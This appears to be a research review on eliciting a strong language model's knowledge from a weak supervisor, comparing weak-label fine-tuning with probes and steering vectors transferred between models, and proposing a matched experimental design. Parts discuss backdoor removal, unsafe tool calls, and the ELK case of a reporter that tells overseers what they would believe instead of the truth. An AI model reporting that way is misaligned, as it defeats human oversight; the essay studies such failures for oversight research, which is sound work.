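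The maps fitted on another trait's texts are therefore more informative, because the arithmetic does not guarantee that they will work. Vectors transferred with these maps did worse than no steering in only 4 of 42 comparisons on the two-choice questions, but in 16 of 42 on open-ended questions about the same traits, scored by GPT-4o mini. The maps do not explain all of these failures, since native vectors also did worse than no steering in 5 of 21 open-ended comparisons. Still, the transferred vectors shifted choices between two answers more reliably than they changed what a model wrote freely. The texts for different traits also share a format, so even these maps were fitted on the kind of question used to test the vectors.

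Including the other four concepts, the tables show vectors doing worse than no steering in 10 of 108 comparisons with a map for the same concept and in 22 of 108 with a map for a different one. (Huang and colleagues' text gives 4 and 17 out of 216, which doesn't match their tables.)

How well an emotion vector transfers can depend heavily on the texts used to learn the map. GPT-4o mini rated Llama 2's replies for fear at 5.74 out of 10 without steering. With a fear vector from Qwen2, the rating was 8.84 when the map was learned from texts about fear and 5.62 when it was learned from texts about another concept. But Huang and colleagues set the steering strength by hand, at 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so weaker steering may explain part of the difference.

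Most of these transfers were between models of about the same size. Huang and colleagues tested weak-to-strong transfer from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2 7B, mainly with a vector for harmful compliance. The vector had a larger effect on the 7B model than on the 0.5B model it came from, so a vector's weak effect on a small model doesn't necessarily limit its effect on another model. However, the map again came from the concept's own texts, so the 7B model's activations on labelled examples helped determine the transferred vector.

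The same concern applies to *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025). According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team trained their maps on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. They mostly used nonlinear maps, and had mixed or negative results with affine ones. Nonlinear maps are more flexible, so they can more easily fit the concept's own examples without capturing a general correspondence.

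Oozeer and colleagues tested safety interventions, including backdoor removal, on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A backdoor is a hidden trigger in the input that makes a model misbehave. The researchers report that vectors from smaller models predictably changed larger models' outputs. They also propose a harder test, in which fine-tuning gives a model useful knowledge tied to a backdoor and the intervention must remove the backdoor but keep the knowledge. This test is sensible because a vector might stop a model from misbehaving just by damaging its abilities in general.

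### Comparing transferred and native vectors

If a transferred vector works as well as a native one, the two should change the model's answers to individual questions in the same way. Bello and colleagues tested this on 13 sets of two-choice questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it agrees with narcissistic statements. They steered Gemma-2 9B with its own vector and then with one transferred from Gemma-2 2B through a map fitted on general text. For each question they measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other, then correlated the scores from the two vectors. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for preferring short-term rewards to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching.

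A vector that does nothing can also produce a high correlation. Suppose three questions have scores of −1, 0 and 2 without steering, and the native vector adds 1 to each, giving 0, 1 and 3. A transferred vector with no effect leaves the scores at −1, 0 and 2, which still correlate perfectly with the natively steered scores. The average squared difference between the two sets would reveal the problem, because it is 1 in this example. Bello and colleagues also report this measure, and it was always below 0.1. But whether that is small depends on how far the native vector moved the scores, and the comparison doesn't include an unsteered model or a random vector.

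The experiments on refusals do include an unsteered model. Transferred vectors had effects similar to those of native vectors, in both directions between the 2B and 9B models. The averages came from 15 responses at each steering strength, so the experiments could have missed moderate differences.

Bello and colleagues also mapped steering vectors from the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the 2B model, instead of from the model's raw activations. They used these vectors to make the 9B model write in capital letters, mention dogs or continue in French. The vectors steered more effectively than those mapped from activations. They had expected this, because recovering the active features from an activation can lose information. Another possible reason is that the autoencoder has far more features than the 2B model has dimensions, so a map from features can produce directions that a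 linear map from activations can't.

Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by steering Gemma-2 2B and 9B to reply in European languages other than English. For each language, they built a vector from 100 paired examples in that language and English. They then gave the models 163 prompts that didn't specify a language and counted the replies in the target language with no steering, with a native vector and with a transferred one. The language of a reply is easy to check, and the unsteered replies provide a baseline.

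On average, the transferred vectors steered the models towards the target language, but the average describes few of the languages. When Chen and colleagues divided each transferred vector's success rate by the native vector's, the ratios clustered near 0 and 1, meaning that the transferred vector either hardly worked or worked about as well as the native one. More common languages tended to transfer better, perhaps because the map was trained on more text in those languages.

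Languages are very similar concepts, and all the vectors went through the same map between the same two models. If the map can still preserve one language and lose another, an overseer who gets good results on several test concepts can't be sure that the next one will transfer.

### Transferred probes

Probes avoid some of these difficulties because their accuracy is easy to measure. Besides the sparse probes that failed on some datasets, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M that read the whole activation vector, then transferred them to Pythia-160M without retraining. Averaged over eight datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M.

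So the map preserved the information these probes needed. But the native probes did only about as well as the smaller model's probes, even though they had correct labels and full access to the larger model's activations. A transferred probe can hardly draw out additional knowledge on tasks where the strong model's own probe has little advantage.

Sudakov and colleagues used questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA to test a probe for hallucination, meaning that a model gives a false answer to a factual question. In their terminology, the source is the model whose activations go through the map, and the target is the model for which the probe was trained. Results for applying a weak model's probe to a strong model therefore appear under "bigger to smaller", although the smaller model is supervising the bigger one.

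The scores below are AUC values. An AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Map | Smaller model's probe reading the bigger model | Bigger model's probe reading the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| MATCHA with layers paired by relative depth | 0.654 | 0.664 |
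| Optimal transport | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| Command-V | 0.605 | 0.601 |

(As in MATCHA's reconstruction results, one pair of Qwen models is the wrong way round.)

MATCHA's learned layer map gave a clear advantage only when the bigger model's probe was applied to the smaller model. Weak supervision needs the smaller model's probe to work on the bigger model, and in that direction the map improved the AUC by 0.004, less than the variation of 0.007 between training runs. The resulting AUC of 0.658 means that the probe ranks a negative example above a positive one in about a third of pairs. Without the score of a probe trained on the bigger model itself, it is impossible to tell whether the map lost the signal or the signal was weak to begin with.

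The table also shows that a map can be much better at predicting activations without being much better at transferring a probe. For maps from bigger to smaller models, MATCHA matched its predicted activations to the right prompts 96% of the time, compared with 43% for the optimal transport method, which matches features without training a network. Their probe scores differed by only 0.019. Command-V matched activations to the right prompts more often than optimal transport did (52%), but was worse at transferring the probe.

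In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied a property that is closer to latent knowledge. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before answering, and many of these steps turn out to be unnecessary. The researchers examined whether a model's activations at a step show that the answer will depend on it.

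One study used mathematics problems and five reasoning models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. To label each reasoning step as important or removable, the researchers removed steps one at a time, starting with those that had the least influence on later steps. They kept a removal only if the model could still reach the correct answer and might plausibly have written the shortened reasoning. They then trained a small neural network on the activations at each step to predict these labels. It was at least 80% accurate on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%.

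The probe could do this before the model had written any of the later steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the steps from the text, was at most about 60% accurate even with the full context. This is fairly direct evidence that activations can contain useful information that a capable reader can't easily get from the output.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether models share this information by training probes on one model's activations to predict importance labels from another model's reasoning. Accuracy was high for every pair of models, while activations from a randomly initialised model, used as a control, were far less informative. Because they trained new probes on each model's activations, the experiment resembles training a student on another model's labels more than transferring a probe. The results show that each model's activations contain the information, which is necessary for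 mapping a probe between models, but they don't show that the probe would stay accurate after being mapped.

### Do transferred directions bring out extra knowledge?

Most of the steering tests can't answer this, because they steer towards traits with no right answer, such as whether a reply should be happy or in Danish. The hallucination test does involve facts, but Huang and colleagues steered towards false answers, so a successful vector made the model less accurate.

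TruthfulQA does have right answers. In Dong and colleagues' test on it, a 13B base model steered with a 7B chat model's honesty vector outscored the 7B model, but nearly all of that advantage came from steering only the larger model. The steered 13B model scored 36.5% and the unsteered 7B model scored 31.2%, so transfer recovered 95% of the performance gap if the 13B chat model's 36.8% counts as the ceiling. When the 7B model was steered with its own vector, it scored 36.1%, which is only 0.4 points behind the steered 13B model, or about three questions out of 817.

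The 70B chat model scored 30.2%, below the 7B chat model's 31.2%. Using the 70B chat score as the strong ceiling makes the gap negative, so the performance gap recovered is −2.7, even though the steered 70B model scored 33.9%, higher than both. A benchmark on which the larger model does no better than the smaller one can't show whether a method brings out the larger model's additional knowledge. A chat-trained model's score is also a doubtful stand-in for the strong ceiling.

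The vector built from general facts provides a somewhat better test, because it didn't use the benchmark's questions. Dong and colleagues added it to chat models as well as base models:

| LLaMA 2 chat model | No steering | Vector from the 7B chat model | Vector from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.2% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 13B | 36.8% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 70B | 30.2% | 32.9% | 31.3% |

The 13B model did better with the weak model's vector than with its own. It finished 3.8 points, or about 31 questions, ahead of the steered 7B model, so it was clearly not limited to the weak model's accuracy. But it had been 5.6 points ahead before any steering, so the vector helped the weak model more than the strong one. If the vector mainly drew out knowledge that only the strong model had, one would expect the gap to widen.

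The vector may still have released some. The 13B model's gain of 3.8 points could come from questions that the 7B model also learned to answer, or from questions that the 7B model still got wrong. The total scores would be the same either way, so distinguishing the two cases would require the answers to individual questions.

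## How to compare the two routes fairly

No published experiment appears to have compared both routes on the same models, task and labelled data and scored the results against correct answers. Researchers have mostly tested each route against its own baselines, so it is still unclear which elicits more of the strong model's knowledge and which copies fewer of the weak model's errors.

### The nearest experiment

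The closest study is *PRISM*, which aims to make tool-calling models safer. These models can act through other software, for instance by editing a record or sending a message. Bonás and colleagues gave them harmful workplace requests, like screening out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They counted a response as unsafe if it proposed a valid tool call that advanced the request, even if the model also refused in words. They then estimated a direction associated with unsafe calls and steered the model away from it.

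The estimate is a difference of means with graded labels. The researchers sampled four responses to each request and calculated how the share of unsafe responses varied with the model's activations just before it answered. In one arm, a compressed copy of the same model, which stores its weights in 4 bits instead of 16, supplied the unsafe shares, while the activations still came from the original. In another arm, the researchers estimated the direction in an 8B model and transferred it to a larger one using a map fitted on 1,024 harmless tool-use requests. For comparison, they also estimated native directions from the steered models' own responses.

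Each test condition had 800 responses, from 40 scenarios in five languages with four samples each. The last column shows the change in accuracy on 914 ordinary tool-use tasks.

| Steered model | Source of the direction | Unsafe responses before | Unsafe responses after | Change in points | Ordinary tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own labels | 69.5% | 42.8% | −26.5 | −2.5 |
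| Llama-3.1-8B | Compressed copy's labels | 69.5% | 44.3% | −25.1 | −2.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Its own labels | 20.6% | 14.6% | −6.0 | −0.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Compressed copy's labels | 20.6% | 15.0% | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Its own labels | 48.4% | 18.3% | −29.9 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mapped from the 8B model | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.2 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Its own labels | 18.6% | 16.0% | −2.8 | −0.7 |
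| Ministral-3-14B | Mapped from the 8B model | 18.6% | 10.9% | −7.7 | −0.8 |

(The changes come from matched pairs of responses, so they can differ slightly from the difference between the two percentages.)

The copy's labels worked about as well as the model's own, which is unsurprising because the two directions were almost parallel (cosine 0.98). Steering made ordinary tool use only slightly worse, partly because the researchers had rejected any steering strength that lowered scores on a separate set of tasks by more than 5 points.

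The mapped directions reduced unsafe calls more than the native ones in both larger models, but in Ministral-3-14B the selection procedure had chosen a strength four times as high for the mapped direction. At equal strength, the native direction reduced unsafe responses by 10.5 points and the mapped one by 7.7, though the native direction also lowered ordinary tool use by 3.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the mapped one. In Llama-3.1-70B, where both directions had the same strength, the mapped one's reduction was 5.1 points larger, with an adjusted confidence interval from 0.1 to 12.4.

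The controls make it harder to tell why steering worked. Random directions changed the larger models' unsafe rates by at most 1.6 points. But in Llama-3.1-70B, a direction estimated from shuffled labels cut the unsafe rate by 17.6 points, half as much as the mapped direction. A direction for making any tool call, harmful or not, cut it by 28.4 points. Much of the mapped direction's effect may therefore come from the model proposing fewer tool calls on this kind of prompt. The size of the effect also depends on which AI model judges the responses. For Llama-3.1-70B, the reduction was 12.4 points with one judge and 38.6 with another.

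Comparing the 25-point reduction from the copy's labels with the 35-point reduction from the mapped direction wouldn't show which route is better. The steered models differ in size and in how often they were unsafe before steering. The sources differ too, since one is a compressed copy of the model it steers and the other has about a ninth as many parameters as the model it steers. The copy isn't clearly a weaker supervisor, because the compressed Llama proposed fewer unsafe calls than the original on the requests used to estimate the direction. Both arms also end in a steering vector, so neither trains a student on weak labels. The outcome is how often a model misbehaves, so there are no correct answers from which to calculate the performance gap recovered or the error-copying rate.

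Researchers could easily add a matched version by pairing the 70B model's activations with the 8B model's unsafe shares on the same requests and comparing the resulting direction with the mapped one.

### Studies with half of the comparison

Other studies compare transferred probes with native ones but don't train anything on the weak model's labels. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) transferred probes for toxicity, sentiment and three other properties from Qwen-2.5-7B to other models without using labels from those models. For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes matched or outperformed new probes trained on 500 correct labels. The weakest result was for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) in Mistral-7B, with an AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.97 in the source model.

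Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, come closer to testing latent knowledge. Their probes predict which answer to a question is correct from activations just before the model answers. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations for the same 300 example prompts in every model, rather than fitting a map between models. On two-option versions of MMLU and the science benchmark SciQ, transferred probes had almost the same AUC as probes trained directly on the target model. On TruthfulQA, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.73 with transfer. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the averages combine transfers from smaller to larger models, from larger to smaller models, and between models of similar size.

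In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained large student image classifiers to reproduce the similarities between images in the internal representations of a small model that copes well with blurred or noisy pictures. A student 25 times the small model's size recovered 22% of the gap between its original accuracy and that of a student trained on such pictures. This method did better than matching the small model's activations directly. They didn't compare it with training on the small model's labels, which would have been awkward because the small model sorts images into different categories from the students.

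### A matched design

A fair comparison starts with one weak supervisor for both routes. If the labels came from a fine-tuned weak model and the direction from a probe on the original weak model, the two routes would start with different errors. Using one linear probe for both purposes avoids this:

1. Train a linear probe on the weak model's activations with a set of correctly labelled task examples. Its answers are the weak labels, and its weights are the direction to transfer.
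2. Run both models on a second set of task examples, and have the weak probe label them. Fit a downward map on the same examples.
3. Fit another downward map on an equal number of activation pairs from generic text.
4. Train the students, then score them all on a third set, whose correct labels have played no part in any earlier choice.

The design needs four kinds of student:

| Student | Source of its supervision | Part of the strong model that training changes |
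|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Weak labels | All the weights |
| Linear probe | Weak labels | None |
| Transferred probe, one for each map | The weak probe's weights | None |
| Native probe | Correct labels for the second set | None |

The linear probe on weak labels gives the same answers as the transferred probe when both use ridge regression on the same inputs and scores, so comparing them is a useful check on the code. The linear probe also helps separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of the text. If researchers compared only full fine-tuning on task examples with a probe transferred through a map fitted on web text, and fine-tuning did better, the reason could be the changed weights or the more relevant text. In the full comparison, the gap between full fine-tuning and the linear probe shows the effect of changing the weights, and the gap between the two transferred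 probes shows the effect of the text. Training the linear probe again on hard labels would show how much rounding matters.

Every student should be measured against the same strong ceiling, the strong model's score after full fine-tuning on correct labels. A route that can only read the strong model linearly elicits less if a linear reading misses something, and the comparison should reflect that. The native probe then shows how much of the shortfall comes from this restriction. Suppose a supervisor scores 62% and a linear student scores 70%. Burns and colleagues report average ceilings of 72% for linear heads and 82% for full fine-tuning. Against these, the student recovers 80% of the gap to the linear ceiling but only 40% of the gap to the full one. The results should also include the strong model's untrained score.

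The task must leave room for improvement. In *VERS* (2026), which shortens reasoning models' answers by steering, the larger models already scored between 97.8% and 99.2% on the main test set, so that set couldn't show whether steering preserved their reasoning. The comparison also needs more than one task. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), students supervised by GPT-2 and trained with a confidence loss recovered 61% of the gap on one dataset, 27% on another and −11% on a third. The text must also be the same for every student, because *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that students rarely use as much of the strong model's ability when the supervisor learned from a different kind of data.

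Probes suit this comparison better than steering vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* cautions that a steering vector can shift a model's preference between two answers without changing which one it gives.

### Controls

One control is to send a random direction through the same map. *VERS* does this with a direction mapped from a 1.7B model into larger ones. The mapped direction shortened the larger models' answers, while the random direction lengthened them. This control is stricter than a random direction chosen in the strong model, because it also includes any effect the map has on every direction. For a probe, random weights should give accuracy near 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task. Some random weights will do better by luck, so the comparison needs many draws.

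Another control is to fit the map after pairing each strong activation with the weak activation for a different text. This leaves both sets of activations unchanged but removes the link between them. For ridge maps, it amounts to training a linear student on shuffled weak scores, so the transferred probe should perform at chance on new examples. If it does better, correct labels have probably leaked into the procedure.

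The results in *PRISM* are a reason to also include a weak probe trained on shuffled labels, because directions from shuffled labels had a large effect there while random directions had almost none. Lee and Kondor also transferred their probes into a model with random, untrained weights. The AUC was close to 0.5 for four of the five properties but 0.63 for harmful content, so some of the signal for that property doesn't depend on anything the receiving model has learned.

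### Choosing settings without correct labels

An overseer who needs weak supervision doesn't have correct labels for the strong model's task, so experimenters shouldn't use them to choose settings. The weak probe's penalty is an exception, because they can choose it using part of the first labelled set. They can choose the map's layers and penalty by testing how well the map predicts activations on held-out text. For students trained on weak labels, they can decide when to stop training by measuring agreement with held-out weak labels, as Burns and colleagues did for their linear heads.

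Neither rule is ideal, since the first can favour maps that lose the concept and the second can favour students that copy errors. A separate analysis could use correct labels to find the best setting for each student, then report how much accuracy the realistic rules lost. If one route wins only when correct labels are used to choose the settings, an overseer couldn't count on that advantage. Each route should also get the same number of settings to try.

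The strengths in *PRISM* wouldn't meet this standard, because the researchers chose them by measuring the larger model's behaviour. Choosing them this way makes sense when people can observe the behaviour they want to reduce, but not for questions whose answers they don't know.

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose the test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The weak supervisor gets 700 right, and the strong ceiling is 900. A student trained on the weak labels repeats 150 of the supervisor's 300 errors and makes 50 new ones, so it scores 80%. A transferred probe repeats only 110 but makes 110 new ones, so it scores 78%. (All the figures are invented.)

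The performance gap recovered is

(80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 50% for the student

(78 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 40% for the probe

and the error-copying rate is

150 / 300 = 50% for the student

110 / 300 = 37% for the probe

The student elicits more, yet it also copies more.

Some of this overlap would occur by chance. If the student's 200 errors had nothing to do with the supervisor's, 20% of the supervisor's 300 errors, or 60, would still be among them. For the probe, which makes 220 errors, the figure is 66. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that corrects for this, called error consistency:

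(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If the models' accuracies are a and b, chance agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A value of 0 means that the models' errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and 1 means that the models are always right or wrong together.

The student and the supervisor are both right on 650 questions and both wrong on 150, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which gives an error consistency of 0.18 / 0.38 = 0.47. The probe and the supervisor are both right on 590 and both wrong on 110, for an observed agreement of 0.70. Chance agreement is 0.612, and the error consistency is 0.088 / 0.388 = 0.23.

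Correcting for chance doesn't correct for difficulty, so the ceiling model's overlap with the supervisor is a useful baseline. Suppose that 60 of its 100 errors are also the supervisor's:

| | Student trained on weak labels | Transferred probe | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 780 | 900 |
| Supervisor's errors repeated | 150 | 110 | 60 |
| New errors | 50 | 110 | 40 |
| Performance gap recovered | 50% | 40% | 100% |
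| Error-copying rate | 50% | 37% | 20% |
| Error-copying rate expected by chance | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| Error consistency with the supervisor | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The probe's error consistency is only slightly higher than the ceiling model's, so most of the errors it shares with the supervisor could come from hard questions. The student's error consistency is far higher, which suggests that it copied the supervisor's errors.

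Which of the two is more useful depends on how the answers are used. On its own, the student answers 20 more questions correctly than the probe. But if an expert can settle every question on which the new model and the supervisor disagree, only the errors they share remain, so the student ends up with 850 correct answers and the probe with 890. The expert would have to check 200 questions for the student and 300 for the probe.

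### More than two answers, and useful copying

When a task has more than two possible answers, two models can give different wrong answers, and error consistency counts that as agreement. Goel and colleagues propose a measure, CAPA, that counts only matching answers as agreement. With four options and the same accuracies of 70% and 80%, chance agreement becomes 0.56 + 0.06 / 3 = 0.58, because two models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. For yes-or-no questions with hard answers, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency.

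CAPA can also use the models' probabilities, but using their hard answers is safer for detecting copying. If two models both give the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on every yes-or-no question, their outputs are identical, but the observed and chance agreement computed from those probabilities are both 0.58, so CAPA is zero.

Following the supervisor can also help, because it is sometimes right where the strong model would be wrong. Goel and colleagues trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion, using 15 language tasks. They then divided the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model got them right. Where only the ceiling model was right, students answered 71.9% correctly, which is evidence of elicitation. Where only the supervisor was right, students answered 42.2% correctly, which the researchers attribute to knowledge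 passed on by the supervisor. The second figure may somewhat overstate that effect, because another model trained on correct labels from a different random start would probably get some of those questions right too.

These results also mean that the strong ceiling isn't a true maximum. In Goel and colleagues' averages, supervisors scored 79.2%, students 82.5% and ceiling models 86.3%, so the students recovered about 46% of the gap. If the ceiling also includes knowledge found only in the supervisor, it rises to 89.2% and the share recovered falls to 33%. A matched experiment should report the same division of questions for every student, because a transferred probe and a fine-tuned student could recover the same share of the gap while using different proportions of the two models' knowledge.

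### How many test questions are needed

A thousand questions may be too few to rank the routes by accuracy. In the example, the student leads by 20 correct answers. The standard error of that lead is between about 10 and 20 answers, depending on how often the student and the probe are wrong on the same questions. The lead is therefore about one to two standard errors, which is weak evidence that the student is more accurate. In the worst case, a lead of 2 percentage points would reach two standard errors only with roughly 4,200 questions.

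The difference in copying is much clearer. The student repeats 40 more of the supervisor's errors than the probe does, with a standard error of at most 16. That standard error reflects only variation from the choice of test questions. Training each student several times, with different random starts and different samples of labelled examples, would show how much the results vary with those too.

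## When the strong model knows something the weak model cannot represent

Weak supervision matters most when the strong model represents something its supervisor doesn't. The strong model may represent the supervisor's concept more precisely, or represent a concept the supervisor lacks. It may also represent both the truth and the label the supervisor would assign, and supervision can then elicit that label instead of the truth.

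### The same concept, held more precisely

In Wentworth's detective-story problem, the supervisor identifies roughly the right stories, and the strong model draws the boundary more exactly. Representation transfer and weak-label fine-tuning can then each improve on the supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes depend on something the strong model doesn't represent or is slow to learn. But neither method automatically switches to the strong model's own version of the concept.

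In the earlier example with violent stories, the strong model has a clean feature for detection, but a linear student and a transferred probe fitted on the task's texts both learned a combination of detection and violence, with violence weighted half as much as detection.

An overseer could instead list the strong model's own features, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and choose the one closest to the transferred direction. Here the direction has a cosine of 0.89 with detection and 0.45 with violence, so the overseer would choose detection, which removes the whole error. If the weak probe had given violence a weight of 1.2, the overseer would have chosen violence and discarded detection. The method can therefore improve a roughly correct concept but make a bad one worse. It also requires the strong model to have a single feature for the concept, and Wentworth warned that the model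 might not have one.

Burns and colleagues' confidence loss does something similar for fine-tuning, and it too works only if the strong model already divides most cases correctly. One advantage of full fine-tuning here is that it can elicit a concept that no linear probe can detect in a single layer.

### A concept that the weak model lacks

If the weak model doesn't represent a concept, it has no direction to transfer, which is probably why the smallest Pythia models couldn't supply useful emotion vectors. Even when the weak model has a rough direction, the rank limit can make the transferred direction miss part of the strong model's concept.

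The weak model's labels aren't much better. Suppose they are right 55% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no task, and the errors are random. The difference between the strong model's mean activations for the two labels then shrinks to 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 10% of its full size, so estimating its direction equally well takes roughly 100 times as many labels as it would if they were all correct. At 50% accuracy, the expected difference is zero, so more labels don't help.

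Assuming random errors is also optimistic, because a model that lacks a concept can still beat chance by relying on something that often goes with it. For example, a weak model that can't recognise secure code might favour neatly formatted code, because careful programmers tend to write both. The student would then learn about formatting from either the weak model's labels or its direction, and more data would only make the student better at recognising neat code.

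Weak-label fine-tuning can still be used when the weak model can't represent a concept, because people can label the examples that are easy enough for them to judge and hope that the strong model extends the concept to harder ones. Representation transfer can't use those labels unless the weak model represents the concept too. If it doesn't, the labelled examples are better used to train a native probe.

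### The truth and what the supervisor would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a model can represent the truth and still learn to report something else. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people approve the plan if the diamond looks safe in the predicted video. But some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look the same. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

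The task is to train a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. There are two reporters that training might produce:

- A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
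- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The two agree whenever a person can tell what happened, and they disagree when a plan would fool the person.

Training on flawed labels favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people label 10,000 videos and tampering fools them in 100. The direct translator's answers differ from the labels on those 100 videos, while a perfect human simulator matches every label and so has the lower training loss. More labels from the same people would add more of the same mistakes. With perfect labels, the two reporters would have the same loss, and the result would depend on which one the training method tends to find.

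Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside. They expect people could make these mistakes rare, for instance by penalising an answer only when they are confident it is wrong, or by having an AI critic point out how they might be mistaken. They also expect a method that reliably finds the translator with perfect labels to tolerate a few errors. As a rough guide, if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, the method can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

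Weak supervisors often get 20% to 40% of their labels wrong, so weak-label fine-tuning operates under the conditions that Christiano and colleagues set aside. It can succeed only if the strong model is slow to learn the supervisor's errors. The strong models that Burns and colleagues trained often were slow to learn them, but when the researchers put the supervisor's label in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning recovered almost none of the gap.

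One proposed remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator for one question only has to locate one concept. But the translation may become more complicated as the predictor gets larger and stranger, and the simulator could eventually be simpler.

Another remedy is to favour reporters that read earlier stages of the computation, since the predictor should compute what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a robber rigs the camera first and steals the diamond later, so the predictor could compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is gone. If this reversed order is rare in practice, probes have an advantage, because researchers can choose which layer a probe reads, whereas full fine-tuning can use the entire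 network.

### How the map's text affects a transferred probe

A transferred probe can behave like either reporter. Suppose the strong model represents the truth, t, and the supervisor's answer, s, equally strongly, where each is +1 or −1. The weak model represents only s, and the downward map has to predict s from t and s. The table shows the least-squares fit on three kinds of text, using the smallest weights when several fits are equally good.

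| Text used to fit the map | Transferred probe | Its answer where the supervisor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The weak model is always right, and the strong model doesn't represent the supervisor's opinion (s = 0) | t | Correct |
| The weak model is always right, and s always equals t | 0.5t + 0.5s | A tie |
| The weak model is wrong on 10% of the texts, and s always matches its answer | s | The supervisor's wrong answer |

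No ridge penalty fixes the map in the last row. s always gets more weight than t, so the probe follows the supervisor wherever the two disagree. Steering is also affected, because an upward map fitted on the same text turns the weak model's direction into 0.8 of t plus all of s. The resulting vector pushes the strong model towards both the truth and the supervisor's opinion.

The algebra for linear probes still applies, so a linear head trained on the weak model's scores for the same three kinds of text would give the same three probes. Transfer therefore helps only if it makes text like that in the first row easier to use. It may well, because researchers usually fit maps on general text, which needn't include the task questions that the supervisor gets wrong. However, the probe from the first row works only if the strong model represents truth the same way on difficult questions as in general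 text, and fitting the map doesn't test whether it does.

### Experiments on "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a model's representation of the truth remains readable when its output is wrong. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared. On addition problems with Bob's name, for example, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. When judging whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, it relied on whether the second contained a word like "not" or "never".

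The researchers made 12 datasets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight base models on each, which gave 96 quirky models. The base models were six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each dataset, they called the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard.

In the main test, they trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. This imitates an overseer who can check only simple answers from a model that is behaving well. The probes had never seen a prompt with Bob in it, so they could have learned to read either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to output, since the two differ only for Bob.

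Mallen and colleagues measured success by the share recovered of a gap between two probes, not between a weak and a strong model. The lower end of the gap is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the upper end is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Both AUCs are scored against correct answers. On hard questions, they averaged 0.53 and 0.87.

| Probe | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
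|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference of means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| Two unsupervised methods, fitted on Alice's easy questions | 54% each |
| The same two methods, fitted on all questions | 15% and 36% |

A contrast pair is the same question followed by each of its two possible answers, and the probe takes the activations from both as input. The best probe had an AUC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. When it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts. The share recovered tended to be higher in more capable base models, which is encouraging for oversight.

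The averages combine tasks with very different results. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap for review sentiment, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. On two other datasets, the gap was too small for the percentage to mean much.

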